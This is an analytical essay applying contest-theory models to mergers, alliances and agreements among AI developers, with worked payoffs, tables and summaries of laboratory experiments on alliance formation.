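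This can prevent a merger that would benefit both partners. Suppose A offers to buy B. A will pay at most 13.9, because the merged company earns 25 and A can earn 11.1 without merging. If B thinks that no merger will happen if it refuses, it should accept anything above 11.1. But B may think that A would then buy C instead, which would leave B as the outsider with 25. If B puts the chance of that at more than one in five, it expects more than 13.9 from refusing, so the two cannot agree on a price.

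Developers who expect a wave of mergers may also begin one that looks unprofitable on its own. If two of four equal developers, A and B, merge, they lose 1.4 between them, but their merger leaves three contestants, and the other two, C and D, then have a reason to merge as well. If they do, the first merged company earns 25, twice what A and B together earned at the start. Merging first is risky, though, because C would rather D joined A and B than merge with D itself.

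### Whether the merged company keeps both projects running

Huck and colleagues named decisiveness as one of the things that settle whether a merger pays, and the size of its effect is easy to work out. For values of r low enough that every player still takes part, each of n equal players earns

V/n − r(n − 1)V/n².

If a merged company runs a single research programme, a merger that reduces three contestants to two is profitable when r is above 0.86, and one that reduces four to three is profitable when r is above 1.09. The evidence on AI does not settle whether r is above or below these values.

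However, a merged company need not close one of its programmes. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) studies markets where firms compete in a contest and some of them cooperate. The cooperating firms must decide how much effort to put behind each of their products and whether to withdraw some of them. Their choice depends on whether the success function is convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort on a product adds more than the one before. In the ratio form, it is convex when r is above 1, at least when effort is measured as it enters the formula.

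The effect can determine whether a merger is profitable. The table shows what two of three equal developers earn together, assuming that a company with two programmes divides its effort equally between them.

| Decisiveness | Competing separately | Merged, one programme | Merged, two programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| r = 1 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| r = 1.2 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

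At r = 0.5, the merger loses money if the company closes a programme and makes money if it keeps both. The contest is so noisy that closing a programme gives up a good second chance of winning. At r = 1.2, the company does best by putting all its effort into one programme.

A forecaster should therefore ask what the partners plan to do with their two research teams before calculating whether their merger would be profitable. After a merger, what the company does with the teams is also weak evidence about the contest it believes it is in. If it keeps two separate lines of frontier models, it is acting as though r were below 1, but it may also keep a line because its customers are used to it, or close one to save on duplicated salaries.

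### Mergers between unequal developers

Developers often differ in how much progress they get from a given sum. Let cᵢ be what one unit of effort costs developer i, and let S be everyone's effort added together. At r = 1 a developer keeps spending until its unit cost equals what the last unit adds to its expected winnings, which gives

pᵢ = 1 − cᵢS/V.

The chances of winning add to 1, so S equals (n − 1)V divided by the sum of the unit costs. Each developer's payoff is then V·pᵢ².

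Suppose A and B each have a unit cost of 1, while C is twice as efficient, with a unit cost of 0.5. C wins 60% of the time and earns 36. A and B each win 20% of the time and earn 4, or 8 together. If A and B merge and their unit cost stays at 1, they win a third of the time and earn 11.1, while C's payoff rises to 44.4. A and B gain 3.1 together and C gains 8.4, so a merger meant to catch up with the leader helps the leader more than it helps the merged pair.

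C could instead merge with A and run the combined company at C's lower cost. The new company would earn 44.4, compared with a total of 40 when C and A were separate, and B's payoff would rise from 4 to 11.1. C and A would gain more from this merger than A and B would from theirs. But if C expects A and B to merge, it can earn the same 44.4 by waiting, so it has no reason to pay anything for A. The leader is therefore most likely to acquire a weaker rival when it doubts that its weaker rivals will merge with each other.

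### Mergers in an all-pay auction

The pattern changes in the most decisive contest, where the highest effort wins for certain. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to A, 80 to B and 40 to C, perhaps because A has the most customers for the winning system. B will never spend more than 80, so A can secure a payoff of 20 by spending just over 80. But if A always spent that much, B would spend nothing, and A would then want to spend less. In equilibrium, both therefore choose their spending at random between 0 and 80, and B sometimes spends nothing. A earns 20 on average, B earns 0, and C stays out.

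If A and B merge and the new company values the prize at 100, its only remaining rival is C, which will never spend more than 40. The company earns 60, three times the 20 that A and B together earned before. Total expected spending falls from 72 to 28. C still earns nothing, so the outsider does not benefit from the merger in this contest.

A merger of B and C gains nothing. The combined company values the prize at 80, as B did, and competition from A still reduces its profit to 0. A merger of A and C doesn't help either, because A's profit depends on its lead over B, which stays the same. If three developers all value the prize at 100, a merger of two still leaves everyone with a profit of 0, because competition with one equal rival is enough to use up the whole value of the prize.

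An analyst who thinks a contest is close to an all-pay auction should therefore look for a merger between the two strongest developers. In the milder contest with r = 1, the number of contestants matters more, and a merger among weak developers can also be profitable.

### Why an alliance earns less than a merger

Suppose now that A and B form an alliance against C. Their efforts add up, they split the prize equally if they win, and each decides alone how much to spend. Let X be their combined effort and z be C's effort. One more unit of effort from A raises the alliance's chance by z/(X + z)², but A receives only half the prize. A and B therefore stop spending when

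(V/2)·z/(X + z)² = 1.

C keeps the whole prize if it wins, so it stops when

V·X/(X + z)² = 1.

Dividing one condition by the other gives z = 2X, so C spends twice as much as A and B together. Substituting this into C's condition gives X = V/9. With a prize of 100, A and B spend 11.1 between them and C spends 22.2. The alliance wins one third of the time and C wins two thirds.

If A and B contribute equally, each expects to win 16.7 and spends 5.6, which leaves 11.1, the same as each would have earned alone. Their joint spending and joint expected winnings both fall by 33.3. C earns 44.4 instead of 11.1. Even a small cost of setting up the alliance would make its members worse off.

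The conditions determine the allies' total effort but not how they divide it. For example, A could contribute all 11.1 and earn 5.6 while B contributes nothing and earns 16.7. Each partner therefore has reason to wait for the other to commit first.

The allies do much worse if A and B cannot commit to a split and must fight over the prize after beating C. In that later contest between two equal players, each spends 25 and wins half the time, so defeating C is worth only 25 to each of them. Replacing V/2 with V/4 in the allies' condition gives z = 4X and X = V/25. The allies spend 4 between them and C spends 16. The alliance wins one time in five, each ally earns 3, and C earns 64.

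| Arrangement among three equal developers | A and B's combined effort against C | Chance that A or B beats C | A and B's joint payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compete separately | 44.4 | 67% | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| A and B merge | 25.0 | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| A and B ally and split equally | 11.1 | 33% | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| A and B ally and later fight | 4.0 | 20% | 6.0 | 64.0 |

The later fight over the prize hurts an alliance much more than free-riding does. Free-riding accounts for the difference of 2.8 between the joint payoffs of the merger and the alliance that splits the prize equally. Now suppose that A and B could agree on their effort against C but still had to fight each other afterwards. Victory would be worth 50 to the pair, they would spend 11.1, and their joint payoff would be 5.6. That is slightly less than the 6 they earn when they also free-ride, because C spends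 more against an alliance that tries harder. Partners who expect to fight over the prize would therefore gain nothing from a promise to try harder, and need an agreement on how to divide the prize instead.

### The alliance formation puzzle

These results come from one simple model. In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) tested how far they extend. Mancur Olson argued that groups are ineffective because their members free-ride. The opposing view, named after Ronald Coase, holds that the members of any group will bargain their way to an efficient arrangement, so a group should be worth at least as much as its parts.

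In Esteban and Sákovics's model, three players of unequal power compete, and two of them may agree to fight each other only after they have defeated the third. They cannot sign a binding contract about effort or the prize. The cost of effort rises with its square, so two players who each do half the work have a lower total cost than one who does it all. Konishi and Pan (2021) point out in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* that this should generally favour alliances.

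Even so, Esteban and Sákovics compared the payoffs numerically for different distributions of power and found no case in which two players both wanted to ally. The partners' joint payoff always fell, and the third player's always rose. With equal power and a prize worth 100, their formulas give each partner 15.1 with the alliance and 22.2 without it, while the third player's payoff rises from 22.2 to 41.2.

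They also considered partners who sympathise with each other's aims, as two developers with similar views on safety might. If each partner values the other's victory half as much as its own, the alliance still leaves both worse off, since the formulas give each 32.8 in an alliance and 38.8 without one. The loss disappears only when the two agree so completely that neither minds which of them wins, and even then the alliance brings no gain.

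Esteban and Sákovics argue that Skaperdas's case for alliances when r is above 1 no longer holds once players choose their effort, because free-riding between the allies can cancel the advantage of size. An alliance that passes the fixed-resource test can therefore still fail when its members control their own budgets, as independent companies normally do.

Alliances are nevertheless common in war, politics and industrial research. Kai Konrad called this mismatch the alliance formation puzzle. Konishi and Pan report his observation that the same disincentives arise in all-pay auctions, so the problem is not confined to the ratio form. Theorists have proposed several remedies, such as partners whose efforts complement each other. Without such a remedy, the theory predicts that two of three closely matched developers might merge but would have no financial reason to ally.

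### What people do in the laboratory

In *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) tested the alliance model with students at the University of Munich. The 2010 version of the paper describes 240 participants. In the main treatments, two players formed an alliance against a third for a prize of 450 tokens, and each player could spend up to 250 on effort. A wheel on the screen, divided in proportion to the efforts, picked the winner. Players kept their roles for 12 rounds, but the computer regrouped them each round so that they could not build a relationship with a partner.

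In one treatment, victorious allies split the prize equally. In another, they fought over it in a second contest. A further treatment doubled the prize to 900 tokens, and players roughly doubled their spending, which suggests that they responded to money. The last treatment had pairs of strangers fight over 450 tokens, as a comparison for the fights between former allies.

The efforts below are averages over the last six rounds, worked out from the paper's estimates.

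| Treatment | Allies together, predicted | Allies together, observed | Single player, predicted | Single player, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 148 | 100 | 137 |
| Later fight | 18 | 134 | 72 | 165 |

Everyone spent more than the theory predicts, as is usual in contest experiments, but the allies exceeded the prediction by the most. The theory predicted that they would spend half as much as their opponent, but they spent slightly more under the equal split. The prospect of a later fight made no statistically significant difference to their effort.

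High effort did not make the alliances profitable. At these average efforts, each ally under the equal split would expect to earn about 43 tokens per round, and the outsider about 80. Allies who faced a later fight would expect to lose about 43 tokens each, because they spent heavily against the outsider and then again against each other. The outsider would therefore come out ahead, as the theory predicted, although the theory was wrong about how hard allies would try.

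Ke and colleagues suggest that players enjoyed winning, or playing, as well as wanting the money. They also suggest that an ally might spend heavily at first to intimidate its partner before the second contest. About a third of allies under the equal split said they had tried to free-ride on their partner's effort, compared with 48% when a second contest would follow.

The published results are closer to the theory than those in the 2010 version. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), allies who would share peacefully spent only half as much in total as the single player, and those who expected a fight spent even less. In the 2010 version, former allies fought each other after a joint victory about as hard as strangers did, but in the published version they fought harder than strangers.

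A second experiment provides further evidence that expecting a fight affects effort. In Ke, Konrad and Morath's *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), victorious allies voted on whether to split the prize or fight for it. If they disagreed, a fight followed nine times out of ten. Players interested only in money should always choose an equal split, which gives each 225 tokens, over a fight, which gives each 112.5 on average. When the peaceful split was unequal, however, the disadvantaged partner often started a fight even though it could expect to lose money by fighting. Allies foresaw this and put less effort into beating the outsider.

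In one treatment of that experiment, allies publicly announced before the contest whether they intended to share peacefully. Most promised peace, but the promises were not binding and did not make fights less frequent. Fights were more frequent and more intense when one ally had contributed much more than the other to the joint victory. Both findings are relevant to two developers that plan to work out the details later, particularly if one of them will supply most of the computing power.

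Being in a group may itself make people more willing to fight. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) let participants choose between a contest and a safe alternative, and kept the expected monetary gain from fighting the same across treatments. Participants chose to fight more often as part of a group than alone. A model in which people care only about money would not predict this difference.

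### Who joins and who stands alone

In the equal-split model, identical players have no reason to prefer an alliance or to avoid one. That changes when players value the prize differently. Suppose the prize is worth 120 to A, 80 to B and 100 to C. If all three compete separately, A earns 25.3 and B earns 2.9. If A and B ally and split the prize equally, half the prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. A then has more reason to exert effort, and once A has exerted as much as it wants to, any effort by B would lower B's own payoff. A therefore supplies all of the alliance's effort and earns 8.4, while B supplies none and earns 15.

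B would gladly join this alliance, but A should refuse. Bloch describes a similar pattern in alliances between states, where small members tend to rely on large ones, which then carry a disproportionate share of the cost. He gives the United States in NATO as an example.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (*Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, 2013) looked for this pattern among 231 participants in Munich, who again competed for 450 tokens. In half of the 30 rounds, the computer decided whether two of the three players formed an alliance. In the other half, the two voted on it, and a coin toss settled disagreements. Because the theory predicts equal payoffs from both options, the experimenters charged a fee of 5 tokens for one of them. In the later rounds, 62.6% of votes were for an alliance when the fee was for standing alone, compared with 49.3% when it was for the alliance.

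Players who had spent most in the imposed three-way contests were less likely to vote for an alliance. By the paper's estimates, someone who spent 50 tokens more than average had about 30% lower odds of voting for one. How much a player had spent inside imposed alliances did not predict the vote, perhaps because both loyalty to a partner and the wish to win raise effort there. When the computer put strong players in an alliance anyway, they spent even more and their partners spent less. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) describe this sorting by motivation in the published version.

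The finding suggests that AI developers should be cautious about who proposes an alliance. A developer eager to share a prize equally may expect its partner to do most of the work, and the most valuable partner may be the hardest to recruit. Students playing for a few euros differ from company boards in many ways, but this part of their behaviour follows from financial incentives that boards also face.

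The votes also affected how much players spent, which the theory leaves out. Allies paired by the computer won 47.3% of the time, although the model predicts 33%. This implies that they spent nearly as much between them as their opponent did, which fits the 2010 results of *Brothers in Arms* better than the published ones. Allies who had voted to form their alliance spent even more, although the strongest players tended to stay out of alliances. Their opponents, who could see how the pair had voted, also spent more. The chosen alliances won 48.2% of the time, hardly more often than the imposed ones, and their average payoff was lower, at 40.4 tokens compared with 46.8.

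## Finding what can make an alliance pay

The alliance of two developers against a third failed under four assumptions: the allies' efforts simply added up, each ally could spend without limit, there was only one prize, and working together did not lower costs. Each proposed remedy drops one of these assumptions or changes how the allies divide the prize. Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* surveys several of these remedies, including efforts that reinforce each other, spending limits, and the exchange of information between allies.

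### Inputs that work better together

Suppose that a developer's progress equals the square root of the product of its chips and researchers. A has 9 units of chips and 1 of researchers, while B has 1 and 9. Each makes 3 units of progress alone, but together they have 10 of each input and make 10. If each developer instead had 3 units of both inputs, they would still make 3 alone, but only 6 together. Against a rival C that makes 5, with r = 1, combining raises the first pair's joint chance of winning from 55% to 67% but leaves the second pair's chance at 55%.

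Konishi and Pan study complementary inputs when allies choose their own effort and fight over the prize after winning. If the allies' efforts are e₁, e₂ and so on, their combined effort is

E = (Σeᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how complementary the efforts are. At σ = 0 they add up as before. Two allies that each contribute 1 have a combined effort of 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 0.75. A higher σ therefore also gives a large bonus just for having a second member, so the thresholds below are not estimates for any real industry.

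For three identical developers and a prize of 100, the model gives the following payoffs when two of them ally. Without an alliance, each earns 11.1.

| σ | Each ally earns | Outsider earns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 34.3 | An ally leaves |
| 0.72 | 11.9 | 16.2 | The alliance holds |
| 0.75 | 13.9 | 11.1 | The outsider is indifferent about joining |
| 0.8 | 18.0 | 4.0 | The outsider joins |

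At σ = 0.6, the extra output does not make up for free-riding and the later fight. At σ = 0.8, the alliance does so well that the outsider joins it. The three players then repeat the original contest within the alliance, and each earns 11.1 again. With three players, an alliance of two holds only when σ is between about 0.705 and 0.75. Konishi and Pan prove that for any number of players, no arrangement of two rival alliances is stable if σ is at most 2/3 or at least 4/5. With four players and σ = 0.75, two pairs can form, and each player earns 9.4 instead of 6.3.

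The upper limit depends on the model's assumption that anyone may join an alliance, as a car dealer may open a showroom on a street of other dealers. This assumption fits AI developers poorly, because two developers can refuse a third. If they do, strong complementarity only makes their alliance more valuable.

The lower limit on σ depends on the winning allies later fighting each other. In a more general version of the model, they can agree on an equal split instead, and with three players, any σ above 0 then makes an alliance of two profitable. At σ = 0.5, each ally earns 18.8 with an agreed split and 5.6 with a fight.

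The most natural case in AI is one developer that holds chips and another that employs researchers. But the model does not apply if each input is useless without the other. Konishi and Pan exclude values of σ of 1 or more, because a single member's departure would then reduce the alliance's output to zero. A team of researchers with no chips cannot compete alone, so it is more likely to sign a supply contract with a chip owner than to form an alliance with it as a rival. The model fits better when both developers could compete alone but each is short of something the other has in abundance.

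### Limits on spending

A budget limit can prevent free-riding. If each ally would spend its whole budget even for part of the prize, joining the alliance does not reduce its effort. The limit also reduces what the allies spend when they later fight each other. *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) shows that budget limits "of an intermediate size" can explain why alliances form. The paper uses an all-pay auction with three players, but the same effect appears in the ratio form.

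Suppose the prize is 100 and each of three developers can spend at most 2 in any one contest. Competing alone, each spends 2 and wins a third of the time, so it earns 31.3. Now A and B ally against C and fight each other if they win. That fight is worth 50 − 2 = 48 to each of them. At r = 2, their combined effort of 4 beats C's 2 with a chance of 16/20, or 80%, and each ally earns

0.8 × 48 − 2 = 36.4.

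At r = 1, the allies win only two thirds of the time and each earns 30.0, which is less than it would earn alone. Under these limits, each earns more by allying when r is above about 1.18. The threshold is above 1 because the allies must win often enough to cover the cost of the second contest.

The spending limit must also be tight. With r = 2, the advantage disappears once each developer can spend about 8. The allies then spend more on the second contest and begin to hold back against C. If the limit applied only to the first contest, the result would be even worse, because at r = 2 two unrestricted players would use up the entire prize fighting each other.

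An all-pay auction shows why the limit can also be too tight. If A and B can each spend 2 and C can spend 3, neither A nor B can expect to earn anything alone, but together they can outspend C. If A and B could each spend only 1, they could not outspend C even together.

*The alliance formation puzzle in contests with capacity-constraints* (Ehrlich, Harmon and Sanders, 2020) tests for this effect in 8,508 plays from college and professional American football. A defence can assign one or two players to cover a receiver. Without limits on effort, the paper's model predicts that two defenders succeed less often than one, because each relies on the other. In the data, two defenders succeeded significantly more often. Limits on effort would produce this result, since a footballer can only run so fast, but teams also choose when to use a second defender, which could affect the comparison. The result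 is also weak evidence about whether companies with flexible budgets would behave the same way.

An AI developer faces a limit of this kind if it has bought every chip its suppliers can deliver this year, but not if it could raise more money and order more chips. A shortage may end before the partners have to divide the prize, in which case they should expect a much more expensive fight.

### Transfers against a rival with several contests

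The contests so far have had a single prize. When two developers face a common rival that must divide a fixed budget among several contests, one can sometimes gain by giving resources to the other. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden, 2024) gives an example with r = 1 in each contest. A and C compete for a prize worth 2, while B and C compete for another worth 10. A and C each have a budget of 6, and B has 1.

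C puts most of its budget into the contest with B, where the prize is larger, and spends only 0.80 against A. If A gives B one unit, B becomes a stronger opponent, so C moves resources to that contest and cuts its spending against A to 0.38. Although A has given away a sixth of its budget, its expected winnings rise from 1.77 to 1.86. B's rise from 1.61 to 2.63.

The gift works because A is much richer than B and has much less at stake. If B started with more than about 2.3 units, C would already have abandoned its contest with A, and A would have nothing to gain. Díaz-García and colleagues also prove that a gift never helps a giver whose only direct competitor is the recipient. Two developers that compete with each other can both gain from a gift only if they are also connected through other rivals, and only for some budgets and prizes.

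A developer can also give up contests instead of money. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies a model in which players spread budgets over many contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. In the paper's example, A has a budget of 0.4 and contests worth 12, B has a budget of 1.6 and contests worth 10, and their rival C has a budget of 1. The payoffs below follow from the paper's formulas.

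| Arrangement | A earns | B earns | C's budget used against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 2.74 | 9.61 | 0.88 |
| B gives A 0.4 of its budget | 4.80 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| A leaves contests worth 1 to B | 2.75 | 10.31 | 0.80 |

When B gives A a quarter of its budget, C spends its entire budget against A and none against B. A still gains because A's budget has doubled. When A withdraws from some contests, C shifts part of its budget towards B, which now has more to lose, and A defends its remaining contests slightly better.

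Shah and Marden show that transferring only budgets or only contests helps both allies in just some cases, while combining the two can help both in almost all cases. If the allies can also pay each other in cash, only their total payoff counts, and every method achieves the same maximum. In the example, the total can rise from 12.4 to 16.5.

The rival has to see the transfer and respond in the right way. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an overview of this family of games, the rival observes the transfer before dividing its budget. A secret gift of chips would not draw a rival away. The gift must also arrive mostly intact. According to *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024), the allies cannot both gain if the whole transfer is lost on the way. Giving chips to a partner whose software cannot use them well would be a partial loss of this kind.

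For AI developers, the separate contests might be coding tools, consumer assistants and government work. A developer strong in government work could lend computing power to a weaker one in consumer assistants, so that their common rival has to defend its consumer business. Agreeing to leave a market to a partner is legally much riskier, because competition authorities generally treat rivals who divide markets as a cartel. These results all assume that the rival's budget is fixed and that unspent resources have no other value. They don't help a forecaster who expects a single decisive contest, because the rival would then have nowhere else to send its resources.

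### Lower costs without joint effort

Rivals can lower each other's costs and still compete, for example by designing a chip together or sharing software that makes training cheaper. Dollinger (2024), in *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, models such partnerships separately from alliances. In the model, a partnership of two cuts each member's cost of effort to half the usual amount, and a partnership of three cuts it to a third.

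Suppose A and B form such a partnership without C, and all three compete separately for 100 with r = 1. A and B each earn 25, and C gives up. If A and B also ally and agree to split the prize equally, they again free-ride on each other's effort. Each then earns 18.8, while C wins half the time and earns 25. Two developers that can lower each other's costs are therefore better off if they do so but keep competing for the prize.

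Even a cost saving of 10%, rather than half, raises each partner's payoff from 11.1 to 12.8 and lowers C's to 8.2.

The benefit depends on keeping C out. If all three join the partnership, each earns 11.1 again, because they all put in more effort when it is cheaper. Releasing the shared software to the public would have the same result. Users might benefit from the extra progress, but the developers would gain nothing in the contest.

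The threat of exclusion can also hold a larger coalition together. Dollinger finds that no alliance is stable without technological partnerships, because every member gains by leaving. But when the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, the threat of exclusion from a partnership of all the players is enough to keep them all in one alliance. The threat is much weaker when costs are proportional to effort, because only the most efficient allies then make any effort, and the cost of effort doesn't matter to the rest.

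### Dividing the prize by contribution

Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, replace the equal split with a rule under which an ally that supplies a third of the effort gets a third of the prize. Let xᵢ be one ally's effort, X the allies' total and z the outsider's effort. The ally's expected winnings are

V · X/(X + z) · xᵢ/X = V · xᵢ/(X + z).

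The X cancels, leaving exactly what the ally would expect to win if it competed alone. The rule removes free-riding, but an alliance that does nothing else gives its members no advantage.

Boudreau and Sanders therefore combine the rule with cost savings that only allies get. The table shows the results when the alliance cuts its members' costs by 29%, one of the values their model allows.

| Cost saving | How the allies divide the prize | Each ally earns | Chance the allies win | Outsider earns |
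|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equally | 11.1 | 33% | 44.4 |
| None | By contribution | 11.1 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 29% | Equally | 14.6 | 41% | 34.3 |
| 29% | By contribution | 17.2 | 83% | 2.9 |

Boudreau and Sanders's payoff formula for the last row is inconsistent with the efforts and chances of winning they report, so the figures here are calculated from those efforts and chances. Each partner would also earn 17.2 with the same cost saving and no alliance. So an alliance that divides the prize by contribution is worth forming only if the partners cannot get the saving through a looser arrangement.

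Boudreau and Sanders find some support in the history of NATO. In its early years, small members relied on large ones because nuclear deterrence protected every member regardless of what it spent. From 1967, NATO planned to answer smaller attacks with conventional forces, so each country's protection depended more on its own army. Studies find no significant sign of free-riding from then until the early 1990s, but it reappeared from about 2004, as members' benefits again matched their spending less closely. This pattern fits the theory, but the 1967 change also made members' forces more complementary, and the two effects cannot be separated using this history.

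Developers that want such a rule must measure contributions. Chips and hours of computing time are fairly easy to count, but a research idea is much harder to value. A rule based only on what the partners can count would reward the partner that supplies the chips and encourage the other to hold back its best researchers. Partners could instead decide together how much effort each will make, which brings them close to a merger. *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (Chang and Sellak, 2025) finds that defenders facing a lone attacker that moves first gain an advantage only if they make their arming decisions together.

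### Sharing information

Allies can also share only information. In Konrad's *Information alliances in contests with budget limits*, each player knows its own budget limit but learns another player's limit only by allying with it. Allies still choose their efforts independently, and the highest effort always wins. Sharing information helps the allies without changing anyone else's payoff. One likely reason is that an ally no longer wastes money on a contest it would lose once it learns that its partner can outspend it.

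In this model, an alliance succeeds without any joint effort. Two AI developers could easily imitate it by telling each other how much computing power they have reserved for next year. But each would rather learn the other's limit and conceal its own, so both must commit to the exchange in advance and be able to verify what they are told.

Whether a player allies can signal how strong it is. Konrad and Morath (2018) study players who do not know how strong their potential partner is. As in the Munich voting experiment, strong players tend to stand alone, so standing alone looks like a sign of strength. Weak players may then stand alone too, to deter opponents. A developer that turns down a partner may therefore be confident, or it may be trying to look confident to its rivals.

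### A checklist for forecasters

Pooling chips, researchers and capital helps on its own only when r is high enough and the partners cannot respond by spending less, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat the partners' combined resources as the benefit. The other remedies work through a better mix of inputs, lower costs, better information or a change in what the rival does.

1. Does each partner have plenty of something the other lacks? Two developers with the same mix of chips and researchers gain little from complementarity.

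2. Is each partner already spending all it can, and will that still be true when they divide the prize? If so, the alliance can pay when r is somewhat above 1.

3. Must the common rival spread a fixed budget over several contests, and will it notice a transfer in time to react?

4. Does cooperation lower the partners' costs but not the outsider's? If it does, check whether they could get the same saving while continuing to compete.

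5. Would knowing each other's limits save the partners money, and can they verify what they are told?

6. Can the partners measure contributions and enforce a division of the prize? A good sharing rule protects the gains from the other five, but with three equal developers and r = 1 it leaves each ally at 11.1 if there are no such gains to protect.

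## Working out how the prize is shared and whether an agreement among all rivals holds

The value of an agreement among all the rivals depends on what each member gets from the prize. Bloch describes the division with a single number, ρ (the Greek letter rho). Each member of a winning alliance of size a gets

V·a^ρ.

At ρ = 0, every member enjoys the whole prize, as when several countries use the same cure for a disease. At ρ = −1, the members divide it equally. At ρ = −2, they fight over it in a second contest, and each of the a members ends up with V/a², as in any contest among equal players. Between 0 and −1, the members can partly use the prize in common. Between −1 and −2, they share it but lose part of it in disputes.

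### An agreement among three developers

Suppose A, B and C agree to stop competing for a prize of 100. Each member that stays gets 100·3^ρ. If C leaves while A and B stay together, C competes for the full 100 against two allies that each get 100·2^ρ if they win. When r = 1 and the allies choose their efforts separately, their combined effort is 2^ρ times C's. C therefore wins with chance 1/(1 + 2^ρ), and its payoff is

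100/(1 + 2^ρ)².

| ρ | How members share | C stays | C leaves, A and B stay together | C leaves, all compete alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each enjoys the whole prize | 100 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| −0.5 | Partly in common | 57.7 | 34.3 | 11.1 |
| −1 | Equal split | 33.3 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| −2 | Second contest | 11.1 | 64.0 | 11.1 |

If C expects A and B to stay together, the agreement fails when ρ is below about −0.82, so an equal split is not quite enough to keep C in. At the threshold, membership is worth 40.7 to each developer, compared with 33.3 under an equal split.

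The missing value could come from something all members can use at once. If 12% of the prize is of this kind and the members divide the rest equally, C does better by staying. Joint research results might qualify, provided a developer that leaves loses access to them.

Larger agreements are harder to keep together. By the same formula, the threshold rises from −0.82 with three developers to −0.60 with four, −0.50 with five and −0.34 with ten. With only two, the agreement holds down to −2, because a developer that leaves has no remaining alliance to exploit.

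### What the others do after one leaves

The result reverses in the last column of the table, where C expects its departure to break up the whole agreement. C then compares its payoff from staying with 11.1, and it does not gain by leaving for any ρ from 0 to −2. The sharing rule and the contest are the same in both columns, which differ only in what C believes A and B will do if it leaves.

C may also be unsure how the others would respond if it left. Under an equal split, it should stay if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that leaving would cause a complete breakup. An analyst therefore needs to ask what each developer thinks the others would do, which public statements may not reveal.

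If C leaves, A and B can also merge. With r = 1, C would then earn 25, less than the 33.3 it gets by staying. The threat is believable because A and B earn more by merging than by forming an alliance or competing alone. An agreement among all three could therefore hold under an equal split if A and B are free to merge, but could fail if a competition authority would stop them.

### Developers that look further ahead

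An analyst can work out what A and B would do from their payoffs instead of assuming it. Below ρ = −1, A and B do better by separating after C leaves. At ρ = −1.5, for example, they each earn 5.8 if they stay together and 11.1 if they separate. C foresees that they would separate and stays, because its share of the agreement is worth 19.2. Above −1, A and B do better by staying together, so C can leave knowing it will face a weak opponent. With three developers that all reason this way, the agreement fails only when ρ is between −1 and about −0.82.

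A worse way of dividing the prize can thus make the agreement more stable, because it also makes the alliance of those left behind less attractive. At exactly −1, A and B are indifferent, and the theory gives no firm prediction for the equal split, the most natural rule.

The tie disappears if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2002) assumes that the cost of effort rises with the square of effort and that alliances split the prize equally. With a prize of 100, each of three players gets 33.3 if all of them agree. A player that left would get 37.5 if the other two stayed together, but those two would get only 21.9 each, compared with 22.2 if they separated. They would therefore separate, and the player that left would also get 22.2, so nobody leaves. The result extends to any number of players who form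 groups one after another, and it remains in the published version (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2006).

The prediction of peace among all three depends on a difference of about 0.3 between those last two payoffs. If A and B saved even a little by working together, or disliked breaking a promise to each other, they would stay together and C would leave.

The threat of collapse is stronger when there are more players and dividing the prize wastes more of it. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, gives an example with five players and the equivalent of ρ = −1.5. Each player gets 9 if all five agree. If one left and the other four stayed united, the one would earn 79 and the four only 1.1 each. The four would then do better by splitting up, since each player earns 4 when all compete alone. The agreement holds because a player that left would end up with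 4 instead of 9. Yet the five would earn more in total if one player did face a united four, about 83 instead of 45, because dividing the prize among five wastes so much of it. When ρ is below −2, the agreement is worth less than open competition, and everyone competes alone.

Some models predict rival alliances instead. *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) assumes that members of a winning alliance always fight each other over the prize, so ρ is −2. An agreement among all rivals then does not reduce spending, because they fight the same contest inside the alliance. Several alliances of similar size can do better, since members free-ride on each other's efforts and everyone spends less. With a prize of 100, four players earn 6.3 each if they compete alone or all join together, but 9.4 each if they form two pairs.

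These pairs are stable only if players look ahead. If one player left its partner, the two former partners would at first earn 25 each while the other pair gave up. That pair would then split, and all four players would be earning 6.3 each again. Garfinkel finds no stable alliance with fewer than four players. She adds that an agreement among all players becomes possible if members can credibly promise to share the prize without fighting. For AI developers, a trusted way to divide the gains could therefore determine whether they form one agreement or two blocs.

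Competing alliances also have a reason to divide the prize by contribution rather than equally. Bloch describes a result by Lee in which two equal alliances both do this, although both would be better off with equal splits. The payoffs Bloch prints do not match this result, but solving the contest for two pairs and a prize of 100 confirms it. Each player earns 18.8 if both pairs split equally and 6.3 if both divide by contribution. If only one pair divides by contribution, its members earn 25 each and the other pair drops out. An agreement among all rivals avoids this pressure because there is no competing alliance.

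Universal agreement is not more common because it is harder to achieve than the models with foresight suggest. They assume that players know each other's payoffs, work out every later move, and can leave only openly. A developer that secretly kept working on its own AI would keep its share of the prize while preparing to win, so whether the agreement can be enforced over time must be tested separately.

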